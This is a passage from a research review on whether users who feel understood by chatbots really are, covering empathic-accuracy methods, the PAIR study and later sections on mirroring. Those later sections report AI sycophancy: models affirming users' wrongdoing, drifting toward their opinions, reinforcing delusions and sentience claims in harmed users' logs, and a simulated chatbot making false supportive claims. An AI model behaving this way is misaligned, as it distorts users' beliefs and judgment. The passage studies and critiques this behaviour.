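A third method is to give the transcript to outside raters, who have no relationship with the partner to protect. This separates how a conversation reads from how it felt to take part in it. In Yin and colleagues' follow-up, outside raters found that the AI offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than the human writers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments with 556 outside raters, who judged the AI's replies more compassionate than those of human experts. But outside raters see only the text, and they often disagree in their judgments of it.

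### How far outside raters agree

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication experts, crowdworkers and three language models rate 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. They asked 21 questions in all and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

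The median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but the median of its item-by-item figures is 0.33.) Crowdworkers gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts saw this as dismissing the other person's feelings. Four crowdworkers each interpreted it differently, one of them as demonstrating understanding.

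For one question, raters predicted how far a reply would make its recipient feel understood. The experts agreed moderately with each other (0.51 to 0.62). Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.53, while the crowdworkers' was only 0.20. These ratings don't measure whether the writer had understood anything.

Some recipients in this group of conversations had rated the replies themselves, so their ratings can be used to check the predictions. The experts' ratings agreed poorly with the recipients', with a median kappa of 0.11 across the relevant questions. The crowdworkers did better, at 0.33, but Kumar and colleagues warn that this may be only because recipients and crowdworkers both tend to rate generously. The experts were fairly consistent with each other but still poor at telling how a reply had felt to its recipient, so a tester who wants to measure felt understanding has to ask the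 recipient.

Language models have the same difficulty. For *SENSE-7* (2025), Suh, Le and colleagues had 109 employees of a large technology company rate the empathy of an AI's replies in their own conversations. GPT-4o then read 672 of these conversations and tried to predict each user's overall rating on five levels. It was right 48.7% of the time. Always guessing the top rating, "very good", would have been right for 314 of the conversations (46.7%). Its predictions somewhat followed the order of the users' ratings (rank correlation 0.37). The users' comments suggest that it did no better partly because many of their expectations appeared nowhere in the conversation.

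Outside raters would have similar trouble with "slackwater". They could tell whether the model's remark about the boats was warm, and perhaps whether it fitted the woman's definition, but they would need her sealed list of answers to judge whether the model had understood her meaning.

### Feeling understood without feeling cared for

An AI label does not always prevent people from feeling understood. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users, all of whom said that they had perceived empathy from a chatbot. They felt understood when it went beyond repeating their words, for instance by remembering details or recognising a feeling they had not mentioned. But most of them did not believe that it cared about them or shared their emotions. (The researchers call this sharing "resonating",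 which is narrower than what other users call resonance.)

One participant described a chatbot as "just understanding on a theoretical level". Another said you "kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in its empathy because this is more comforting. The participants said they had felt understood, but most denied that the model had felt anything. The researchers chose them because they had experienced a chatbot as empathic, so the interviews don't show how common this attitude is. They do show that some users feel understood by a chatbot without holding false beliefs about what it is, so correcting such beliefs would not take that feeling away.

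## Comparing felt understanding with measured accuracy

Someone can know what a chatbot is and still misjudge how well it has understood them. To check for this, a tester has to measure both how well understood the person felt and how accurately their partner grasped what was on their mind in the same conversation. Psychologists have had a method for measuring that accuracy since around 1990.

### Guessing what someone was thinking

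The psychologist William Ickes calls the skill empathic accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition, the "ability to accurately infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings". Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, describe how he measures it:

1. A researcher films two people talking.
2. One of them watches the film alone, stops it wherever she remembers having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was.
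3. The other watches the same film, which stops at the same points, and writes down a guess each time.
4. Independent raters compare each guess with what she wrote.

Raters give a guess 2 points if its content is essentially the same as the partner's actual thought, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different. The score is the percentage of possible points. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged only about 20% for guessing their partner's thoughts, which a man could reach by getting one thought in five right or coming close on two in five. Yet the same men rated the quality of their relationship at about 40 out of 45.

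A guess can also score well without any insight into the particular person because, as Hodges and colleagues note, people base their guesses partly on what they know about people in general. A researcher could estimate how much this general knowledge contributes by scoring the same guesses against notes from somebody else who had a similar conversation. Some accuracy also comes from knowing the person. In an early study that Hodges and colleagues describe, friends guessed better than strangers because they knew what the other person was talking about. A chatbot with a long conversation history might have the same advantage, and a tester could check by having a copy without the history make the same guesses. A chatbot that only reads text could still guess with some accuracy, since accuracy in Ickes's procedure depends more on people's words than on their body language.

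These studies seldom ask the person whose thoughts are being guessed how well their partner understood them. Hodges and colleagues point out that a wrong guess usually goes unnoticed unless the guesser says it aloud or acts on it. So people may well feel strongly understood by a partner who scores low on accuracy, but we can't tell from most of this research how often that happens.

### How well speakers judge whether they got through

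In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly studied 40 pairs of speakers and listeners. Each speaker read ambiguous sentences aloud, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and tried to convey one meaning. The listener chose the meaning they thought the speaker intended, and the speaker judged whether the listener had understood.

Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that listeners misunderstood 39% of the time. When listeners did understand, speakers thought they had failed only 12% of the time. Schonwlad adds that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. The last figure cannot be right as described, because it would require more misunderstandings than the 39% that occurred. The figures are consistent if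 speakers instead failed to notice 46% of the misunderstandings. In that case, speakers thought they had been understood about 72% of the time (0.88 × 61% + 0.46 × 39%), but they were understood only 61% of the time. Each sentence had two meanings, so a listener who guessed would have been right about half the time.

People who heard the recordings and knew what the speaker meant did not systematically overestimate the listener's understanding. So knowing the intended meaning is not enough to produce the illusion, and speaking seems to contribute. This is another reason to have a friend judge whether the chatbot grasped "slackwater", even if the friend knows what the woman meant.

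The speakers were too optimistic, but they could partly tell when they had been understood. On the same reading of the figures, they thought they had got through in 88% of the cases where the listener understood and in 46% of the cases where the listener did not. The listeners were much worse at judging their own understanding, as they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

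People may overestimate their understanding more when the language is familiar. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect from northern Jiangsu. Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more with the Chinese dialect. The closer language increased listeners' confidence more than their understanding. A chatbot that writes like its user may have a similar effect, but the study did not test that.

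*The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (Riehm, 2026), a theoretical paper without data, uses two terms from research on couples. Felt understanding "tracks" accuracy if the two rise and fall together. It has a "directional bias" if it is generally too high or too low. Keysar and Henly's speakers showed some tracking and a bias of about 11 percentage points. A woman who always feels somewhat better understood than she is could still use the feeling to tell a good conversation from a bad one, but only if it tracks accuracy at least partly.

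### Felt understanding in 1,093 conversations

*PAIR*, a preprint by Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), tests for tracking with an AI partner. The partner, also called PAIR, is a conversational agent that helps people with everyday emotions and uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read them. Nineteen American adults aged 18 to 33 used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions, about 58 each.

In each session, the user described something that had happened and rated on nine-point scales how pleasant they felt (valence), how stirred up (arousal) and how much in control (dominance). The model estimated the same three ratings from the user's description and its notes on earlier sessions. The user and the agent then talked for about ten turns, usually for less than three minutes, and the agent suggested something that might help. Afterwards the user rated their feelings again, and rated from 1 to 7 how well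 the agent had understood them.

Felt understanding averaged 5.45 out of 7. The table shows how accurate the model's first estimates were and how felt understanding was related to the size of its errors.

| Scale | Average error (points) | Correlation of estimate with user's rating | Correlation of error with felt understanding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 1.20 | 0.68 | −0.165 to 0.150 |
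| Dominance | 1.30 | 0.54 | −0.052 to 0.256 |
| Arousal | 1.65 | 0.24 | −0.076 to 0.134 |

If users felt better understood when the model read them more accurately, larger errors should go with lower ratings, and the correlations in the last column should be negative. Quan and colleagues report only intervals for these correlations, and all three include zero. The intervals also make a substantial link in the expected direction unlikely, since even the most negative value in the table, −0.165, would account for less than 3% of the variation in felt understanding.

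Felt understanding was only weakly related to mood. Users who gave higher ratings for understanding also reported a larger improvement in valence (correlation 0.134, interval 0.061 to 0.208), which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Valence fell by 0.27 points on average in sessions where the user corrected the agent and rose by 0.56 in the others. Feeling understood may have cheered users up, or users who cheered up for other reasons may have rated the agent more generously. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much better users would have felt after just writing the event down.

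### What the missing link could mean

The users never saw the numerical estimates, so feeling understood may still be related to being understood. If the model put a user's mood at 6 when the user had rated it 3, the user had nothing to object to unless the mistake showed in the conversation. It may have shown only faintly, for instance in the kind of advice the agent chose.

An experimenter could expose users to the agent's mistakes by giving it a deliberately wrong estimate in a random half of the sessions, after users had consented to this possibility. The agent would also have to state its estimate in words, such as "you sound more relieved than upset". If people felt just as well understood when the estimate was wrong, that would be strong evidence that the feeling does not depend on this kind of accuracy. If their ratings fell, the original result probably occurred because the estimates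 were hidden from users.

A more serious problem is that the agent may have understood something that the numbers did not measure. Suppose a user is upset because a friend laughed along when somebody mocked her. The agent might misjudge her mood by two points and still work out that the friend's laughter hurt her. It would then deserve her high rating. Fourteen of the nineteen participants described cases in which the agent inferred feelings or causes they had not named. The first estimate also came before the conversation, so it could not reflect anything the agent learned by asking questions.

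Research on people suggests that this is a real possibility. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* explains that Ickes's procedure scores the content of thoughts, not just how positive or negative someone feels. Another method asks observers to track only how positive or negative the person feels, using a sliding scale. Hodges and colleagues mention a study that used both methods and found no correlation between the scores. In a study of 101 people, Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023) similarly found only a weak link between recognising emotional expressions and inferring unspoken thoughts and feelings (*Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*).

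Using Ickes's procedure with the chatbot would fix this. After the conversation, the user rereads the transcript and privately writes down what they were thinking and feeling at several points. A copy of the model receives the transcript up to each point and writes its guess. Raters who haven't seen the user's ratings then score the guesses. If felt understanding were still unrelated to accuracy, it would be much harder to argue that the researchers had measured the wrong thing.

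The high ratings are also a problem because they leave little variation for accuracy to explain. The average was 5.45 with a standard deviation of 0.81, so most sessions probably received a 5 or a 6. The study may have encouraged high ratings, because a rating of 4 or below prompted the user for a correction, and users in a hurry could avoid this by choosing 5.

Unreliable ratings also weaken a correlation. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't noise. As a rule of thumb, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation between error and felt understanding were −0.4 and both measures had a reliability of 0.4 (an invented figure), the observed correlation would be −0.16, which is just inside the interval for valence but outside the other two.

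Asking every user for a correction, whatever their rating, would help. So would asking which of two recent sessions showed better understanding, since users could not then rate everything alike. The tester could include some sessions with replies written for somebody else. These would provide the content-free baseline that PAIR lacks, and should produce some low ratings if people can tell the difference. The analysis should compare each person's sessions with that same person's other sessions. Quan and colleagues pooled all the sessions, which could hide a link between ratings and accuracy within each person if the people who were hardest to understand also tended to give the highest ratings.

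The interviews suggest that users noticed more than their ratings show. Eight participants said the agent had misjudged how strongly they felt, and one found its readings "way too extreme". Twelve said it had forgotten things, and nine said their corrections did not last or that they eventually stopped correcting it. Riehm proposes using such failures as a test. In some blocks of a conversation, a scripted or model-driven partner would carry corrections forward, while in others it would repeat the mistake or say hardly anything specific about the person. If people felt just as well understood when the partner repeated a corrected mistake, their feeling would not depend on whether the partner learned from them.

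PAIR shows that a high rating for understanding is almost no indication of whether the model's numerical estimate was right. We don't yet know whether it indicates anything about the rest of what the model understood.

### Asking questions without improving the answers

Zheng and colleagues tried to change how understood people felt while keeping the number of errors fixed. Participants whom the assistant had asked clarifying questions rated its understanding of their requirements and preferences at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the others (p = 0.020).

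The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, with the same number of errors for both groups, so the questions did not make the recommendations more accurate about the stated requirements. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group.

The group with the questions accepted more of the faulty recommendations, but also more of the correct ones, 76% compared with 61%. The gap between acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups, at 24 and 22 percentage points. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, without making them much worse at telling good ones from bad. We would expect this if feeling understood makes people lower their standards by a similar amount for every answer.

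We can estimate how far the higher ratings were justified. Each recommendation involved three choices, each between two possible preferences. When the assistant asked about two of the choices, it followed the participant's answers on those and picked at random on the third, so it should have matched the participant's preferences on about 2.5 of the three. When it asked no questions, it picked at random on all three and should have matched about 1.5.

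Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a better-fitting answer. To do that, they would need one group that answered the questions but received randomly chosen options, and another that received well-fitting options without being asked, perhaps based on a form they had filled in for the experimenter beforehand. If the first group still felt better understood than people who were never asked, being asked would be enough to make people feel understood, even when the options they received were not based on their answers.

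### Can a model tell what two people share?

The woman with the private word could also ask her chatbot whether it means the same thing by the word as she does. Its answer would be useful only if it can distinguish a meaning that two partners have established from one that they merely could share. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which can process images as well as text, can make this distinction.

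The study used recordings from the HCRC Map Task, in which one person (the giver) describes a route on a map and another (the follower) draws it on their own map. Neither can see the other's map, and the two maps differ slightly. In one case, the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has one. "The parked van" then means the upper van to the giver and the lower one to the follower, and both may carry on without noticing the mismatch.

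The researchers had 13,077 such expressions from 128 conversations, annotated with what each person took the expression to refer to. The two people meant the same landmark in 72.1% of cases. In 26.0% they had not yet settled on one, and in 1.8% (239 cases) they believed they agreed but had different landmarks in mind. The model read the conversation as an outsider and judged, yes or no, whether the two interpretations matched.

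Li and colleagues varied how much of the conversation the model could read and what it knew about the maps. The table gives some results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they studied most closely, when it could read from the start of the conversation to the end of the current stretch of the route.

| Map information | Answered yes | Right when the meaning was shared | Right when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
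| None | 51.5% | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 51.8% |
| Giver's map only | 79.1% | 87.9% | 43.6% |
| Follower's map only | 79.4% | 87.2% | 40.8% |
| Written description of the differences | 71.6% | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Two blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.0% |

Information about the maps made the model more likely to label the two people as agreeing, including when they did not. A written description had nearly the same effect as the images, while blank images had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the two people have agreed on it. The model also became more confident in its wrong answers.

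Their case for over-prediction is stronger with one map than with two. With both maps, the model answered yes 72.7% of the time, almost as often as the two people really agreed. The gap between its yes rates for shared and unshared meanings also grew, from 27 percentage points without maps to 34 with both. Some of the shift towards yes therefore corrected an earlier tendency to say no too often. Still, its overall accuracy with both maps was 73.7%, hardly better than the 72.1% it would have reached by always saying yes. With only the follower's map, it detected just 25.5% of the real misunderstandings, compared with 47.3% with no map.

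The other models varied. With both maps, Qwen3-VL-2B answered yes much more often (70.7%, up from 48.3%). Gemma-3-4B rose from 27.9% to 40.0% and Gemma-3-12B from 10.7% to 23.1%, both still far below the rate at which the people agreed. Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 36.8% to 22.5%. All five models are small and open, so we can't infer from these results how the much larger models behind popular chatbots would do. The answer key is also less certain than in Ickes's procedure, because annotators, apparently with a language model's help, used recordings made decades earlier to work out what each speaker had meant.

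The models were also judging other people's conversations, and a chatbot may judge its own more or less accurately. The woman's friend could test this by adding one question to the test with the sealed list. After the model has decided whether a new situation is slackwater, the friend asks how likely it is that the woman decided the same. If the model answers 90% each time and they agree on thirteen cases out of twenty, its assurance that they understand each other is very weak evidence that they do. If it gives lower probabilities for the cases where they differ, its estimates give some indication of where its understanding of her word fails.

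## How users and models come to mirror each other

The woman may distrust her chatbot's assurances and still be impressed by how well they agree. After several evenings, they describe her marriage in the same phrases and take the same view of her husband. Their agreement is evidence of understanding only if it would have been less likely without understanding. Mirroring, which means adopting a conversation partner's words, style, opinions or framing, can produce the same agreement without any understanding. The model may have repeated her view of her husband, or she may have adopted the model's.

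### Why models come to agree with their users

Developers first train a language model to continue text. People then compare or rate its replies, and the developers train it further to produce more replies like those the raters preferred. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so this training can reward sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduces measures of sycophancy, reports that the preference ratings developers use in training implicitly favour sycophantic replies.

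A model can also pick up an opinion from the conversation itself. The attention mechanism described earlier has many parallel units called heads, and each passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies "opinion heads" that help make a model give way to its user. In one test, the model answers a question correctly, the user rejects the answer and proposes another, and the model switches. The researchers swapped the activity of single heads between prompts to see how much each affected the answer. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as in a simpler test, where the user gave the opinion along with the question.

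Models sometimes shift towards a user's view gradually. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had simulated users take one side of an issue for five turns. When the users questioned the model directly, it moved towards their side in 51.0% of conversations, typically from a neutral start. When they argued with it instead, it moved in only 36.3%, mainly because it had already conceded their arguments in the first turn.

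### Longer histories and stored memories

If agreement grows over weeks of conversation, a user may think that the model is getting to know them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement grows this way with 38 American students, who each asked a chatbot roughly 90 of their own everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each account ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

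The models answered with no conversation history, with a student's conversation history, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model had extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the student's conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
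| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Jain and colleagues also tested a control history of unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks. It raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini, two weeks of a student's own conversations had no more effect than the same amount of unrelated text. The large increases with memory profiles are also hard to interpret, because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have caused much of the increase.

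The researchers then looked at whether the models imitated the students' outlook. Two of the models explained possible government policies on ten political topics, and the students rated, on a four-point scale, how close each explanation was to their own views. The conversations alone made no reliable difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views than when it could infer nothing.

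Stored memories can affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with them. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs objective questions with memories that contain strong or biased opinions, and finds that models mirror the bias even when the user applies no pressure. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this "memory-induced sycophancy". If the woman's app has stored a note that she feels deeply understood, the model may agree with her in a new chat because of that note.

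### People take on a model's opinions

Models also influence users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On 2,000 posts from one Reddit forum, whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Across three collections of questions and statements, the paper reports that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. The 51-point gap overstates the usual difference, because the researchers selected only Reddit posts where members had sided against the writer, which fixed the human rate at zero. The rates also leave out replies that took no explicit position. On general requests for advice, a typical model took an explicit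 position in only 885 of 3,027 replies.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Some participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one AI-written reply, while others discussed a real conflict from their past with a model for eight turns. In each experiment, half the replies or chats affirmed what the person had done and half disapproved. The table shows how much the affirming version changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving version.

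| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

After an affirming reply, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. Neither the reply's style nor its label as human or AI significantly changed these effects. Participants trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much when they thought an AI had.

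The experiments had no neutral reply because participants tended to read attempts at one as affirming, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them less sure. Either way, people moved towards the model's verdict. They also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. If developers train on ratings like these, the next model is likely to affirm its users even more.

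People may not notice how much a model has changed their opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports spoken conversations in which a model either took no side on an issue or argued that something had gone "too far" or "not far enough". Participants felt more aligned with the model when it was sycophantic, especially when it took a side. Their opinions changed by different amounts in different conditions, but their ratings of how persuasive the model was did not reflect those differences.

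Users also learn how to talk to a particular system. Nine of the nineteen people who used the emotional-support agent PAIR for two weeks told Quan and colleagues that they had adapted their wording or approach. One learned to name emotions outright, and another used as few words as possible. Participants' descriptions of events became about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the two weeks. Some of this was loss of interest, since one person shared less after getting repetitive advice. But if users learn which wording works, conversations can go more smoothly without the model understanding users any better.

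### How agreement feeds back into belief

A user who becomes more confident will probably express her view more often, which gives a sycophantic model more to agree with. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a formal model of this loop. A simulated user is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. Each round of the conversation goes as follows:

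1. The user states one of the hypotheses, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence.
3. If it is impartial, it reports one of them at random. If it is sycophantic, it makes whichever claim best supports what she has just said, even if the claim is false.
4. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by the rules of probability.

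In the simulations, a piece of evidence points to the true hypothesis with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5. Each claim supporting a hypothesis therefore multiplies the user's odds on that hypothesis by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5.

Suppose the woman starts at even odds that her chatbot has grasped the word "slackwater". With these numbers, one encouraging reply raises her odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A second takes her to 69%, a fifth to 88% and a twelfth to 99%. But if the chatbot encourages her whenever she sounds hopeful, whether or not it has grasped the word, its replies are no evidence and she should still be at 50%.

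The loop comes from the first step. At 50% she is as likely to voice a doubt as a hope, and a sycophantic reply to a doubt would lower her confidence again. At 69% she voices hope more than two-thirds of the time, so she gets more encouragement and becomes surer. If she happens to voice hope early on, that can be enough to start the loop.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The simulated user almost never became 99% sure of the false hypothesis with an impartial chatbot, but did so half the time with a fully sycophantic one. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten did measurable harm. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped only partly, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly.

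The result for the warned user is more interesting, because we would expect someone with a false belief about her source to be misled. Real users may discount the fifth compliment in a row, which the simulated user who trusts the chatbot never does. The simulations therefore show that someone who reasons well can still be caught in such a loop, but they don't measure how often this happens to real users.

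### Measuring who follows whom

To measure mirroring in a real transcript, a tester needs a score for how similar two turns are. The score could be the share of words the turns have in common, or a program could convert each turn into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compare the lists. The tester then averages the score over all pairs of neighbouring turns, one from each partner.

This average will be fairly high even without mirroring, because both partners are talking about the same divorce. The tester therefore shuffles the conversation's turns many times and recalculates the average each time. If adjacent turns average 0.62 in the real order and 0.55 when shuffled (invented figures), only the 0.07 difference depends on the order of the turns. Some of that difference will come from ordinary relevance, since an answer resembles its question.

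A tester can find out who follows whom by comparing each turn with the other party's turn just before it. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, did this for emotional tone. Visitors to a Danish science museum took turns with GPT-4o writing stories, with each new visitor continuing where the last had stopped, which produced 27 stories and 3,230 exchanges. The model's tone followed the visitors' tone, but the visitors' tone did not follow the model's (p = 0.93). If both had been responding to the plot, we would expect a correlation in both directions, so the model probably followed the visitors. When the researchers replaced the visitors with a second copy of the model, each copy's tone followed the other's.

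The 768 visitors or groups made only about four contributions each, which gave them little time to pick up the model's tone. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might behave differently.

Fundal and colleagues also report a "rubber-band effect", in which the gap in tone between visitor and model changed early in a session and then moved back. They base this on a slope of −0.68 between the early change and the later one, or −0.45 with two AIs. But three unrelated random numbers of equal spread would give a slope of −0.5, because an unusually high middle value makes the first change positive and the second negative. The result is therefore very weak evidence of a pull back to the starting point.

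Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for influence over several turns in the chat logs of 19 harmed users from an earlier study by Moore and colleagues. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was sentient. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn.

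| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's message affects the chatbot more strongly at first, but the chatbot's effect on the user lasts longer. On the fitted curves, the chatbot's influence becomes the larger of the two after a little over two turns. By then both have fallen to about 0.17, which raises the odds of another delusional message by less than a fifth. A single message therefore has little lasting influence on the other partner, though many in quick succession can add up. The strongest influence on average was the chatbot's on its own later messages.

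When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than an experiment. For example, a bad week could make a user both write more delusional messages and ask more leading questions. The labels may also have exaggerated the influence between user and chatbot. The labelling model's input included the three messages before each one it labelled, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made it label an ambiguous user message as delusional too. A tester could check this by labelling a sample of messages without the preceding ones.

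### A technical measure called resonance

Copying also leaves open who brings new ideas into a conversation and whether they last. Fundal and colleagues measured this with three quantities, all based on how well a language model (Mistral 7B) could predict the text. For a turn *x*:

- **Novelty**(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *p*(*x* | *q*⁻)
- **Transience**(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *p*(*q*⁺ | *x*)
- **Resonance**(*x*) = Novelty(*x*) − Transience(*x*)

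Here *q*⁻ is the 128 tokens before the turn and *q*⁺ the 128 tokens after it. The sum runs over the *n* tokens the model is predicting. (The paper omits the minus signs, but without them the surprise would be negative.) Novelty is the average surprise of the turn, given what came before, and transience is the average surprise of what comes next, given the turn. If the model gives each token of a turn a probability of 1/64, the novelty is 6 bits. If it then gives each token of the following text a probability of 1/16, the transience is 4 bits and the resonance is 2 bits. A turn has high resonance if it was hard to predict but makes the later text easier to predict.

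Visitors' turns were more novel on average than GPT-4o's. This may be partly because a language model measured the novelty, and another model's prose is likely to be easier for it to predict than a museum visitor's. More novel turns also had higher resonance, which rose by 0.973 bits for each extra bit of novelty for visitors and by 0.842 bits for GPT-4o. Fundal and colleagues interpret this as surprising ideas tending to persist.

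But novelty is part of the formula for resonance. If the text after a turn were unrelated to the turn's novelty, transience would stay the same and resonance would rise by exactly 1 bit for each extra bit of novelty. The visitors' figure of 0.973 is close to that, so it is weak evidence that their surprising ideas persisted. Transience was also higher for visitors' turns than for the model's, which means that visitors' turns were less useful for predicting the text that followed. A better test would replace the text after each turn with text from elsewhere in the same story and check whether the real continuation is easier to predict.

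This resonance is a property of text and is unrelated to the mutual attunement that users call by the same name. Two programs can produce it without a person taking part. The two kinds of resonance may even diverge. A warm paraphrase of what someone has just said might be what makes them feel understood, but it would have low novelty because it is easy to predict.

### The reversal test

A tester can also check for mirroring by reversing the user's opinion while keeping the content the same. *ELEPHANT* does this with moral conflicts, describing one quarrel from each side and asking a model separately whether each person was in the wrong. If the model clears both, its judgement depends on who is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the two verdicts contradict each other. Since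 sycophancy differs between models and settings, a user should run the test in the app they normally use.

The same method can test a model's statement that it understands. The woman's friend could make copies of the conversation and add a last message to each in the woman's style. In half the copies, the message says she believes chatbots truly understand people, and in the other half it says she believes they understand nothing. The friend then asks the model in each copy whether it understands what the woman means by "slackwater".

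The added message should be about chatbots in general. If the user wrote that this chatbot had misunderstood her word, the model could reasonably become less confident, since she knows what she meant. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test for counting every changed answer as sycophancy, including justified ones.

The friend should also make copies that leave out her definition and every discussion of the word. A model that reports its understanding accurately should claim to understand less when it has less information. The table shows an invented result for 20 copies of each kind.

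| What the copy contains | Claims to understand when she believes chatbots understand people | Claims to understand when she believes they understand nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| The conversation without her explanations of the word | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Changing her opinion of chatbots removes 13 claims of understanding, but deleting everything she said about the word removes only one. This model's claim to understand would therefore reflect what she already believes about chatbots and give her almost no evidence of whether it has grasped her word.

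She could use the same two messages to test a statement such as "I feel this connection too". If the answer reverses with her opinion, it is no evidence of what the model feels. If the answer stays the same, it still doesn't show that the model feels anything, because training may have taught the model to always claim feelings or always deny them.

There is good reason to doubt a model's statements like "I feel this connection too." Models shift their stated opinions towards the user's within five turns, and Moore and colleagues found frequent claims of sentience and pervasive sycophancy in the logs of harmed users. Mehta and colleagues' results also suggest that a chatbot that has made such a claim is more likely to repeat it. Ten declarations of closeness in one conversation are therefore much weaker evidence than ten from separate copies of the model. However, none of these studies tested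 whether reports of feeling were accurate, so they don't show how often such reports are wrong.

### People who understand each other also converge

Mirroring doesn't rule out understanding. Old friends pick up each other's phrases, and a caller who repeats a telephone number back to the operator shows that they heard it correctly. Sometimes a partner has to understand something before mirroring it. In Jain and colleagues' study, the models' political explanations moved towards the students' views only when the models had correctly inferred those views, though they may have inferred no more than which party each student would vote for.

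If the woman's chatbot fails the reversal test, its claim to understand "slackwater" is no evidence that it does. It may still understand the word, though, and sort new cases as she does. The sealed list tests whether it can, because the model can't copy answers it has never seen.

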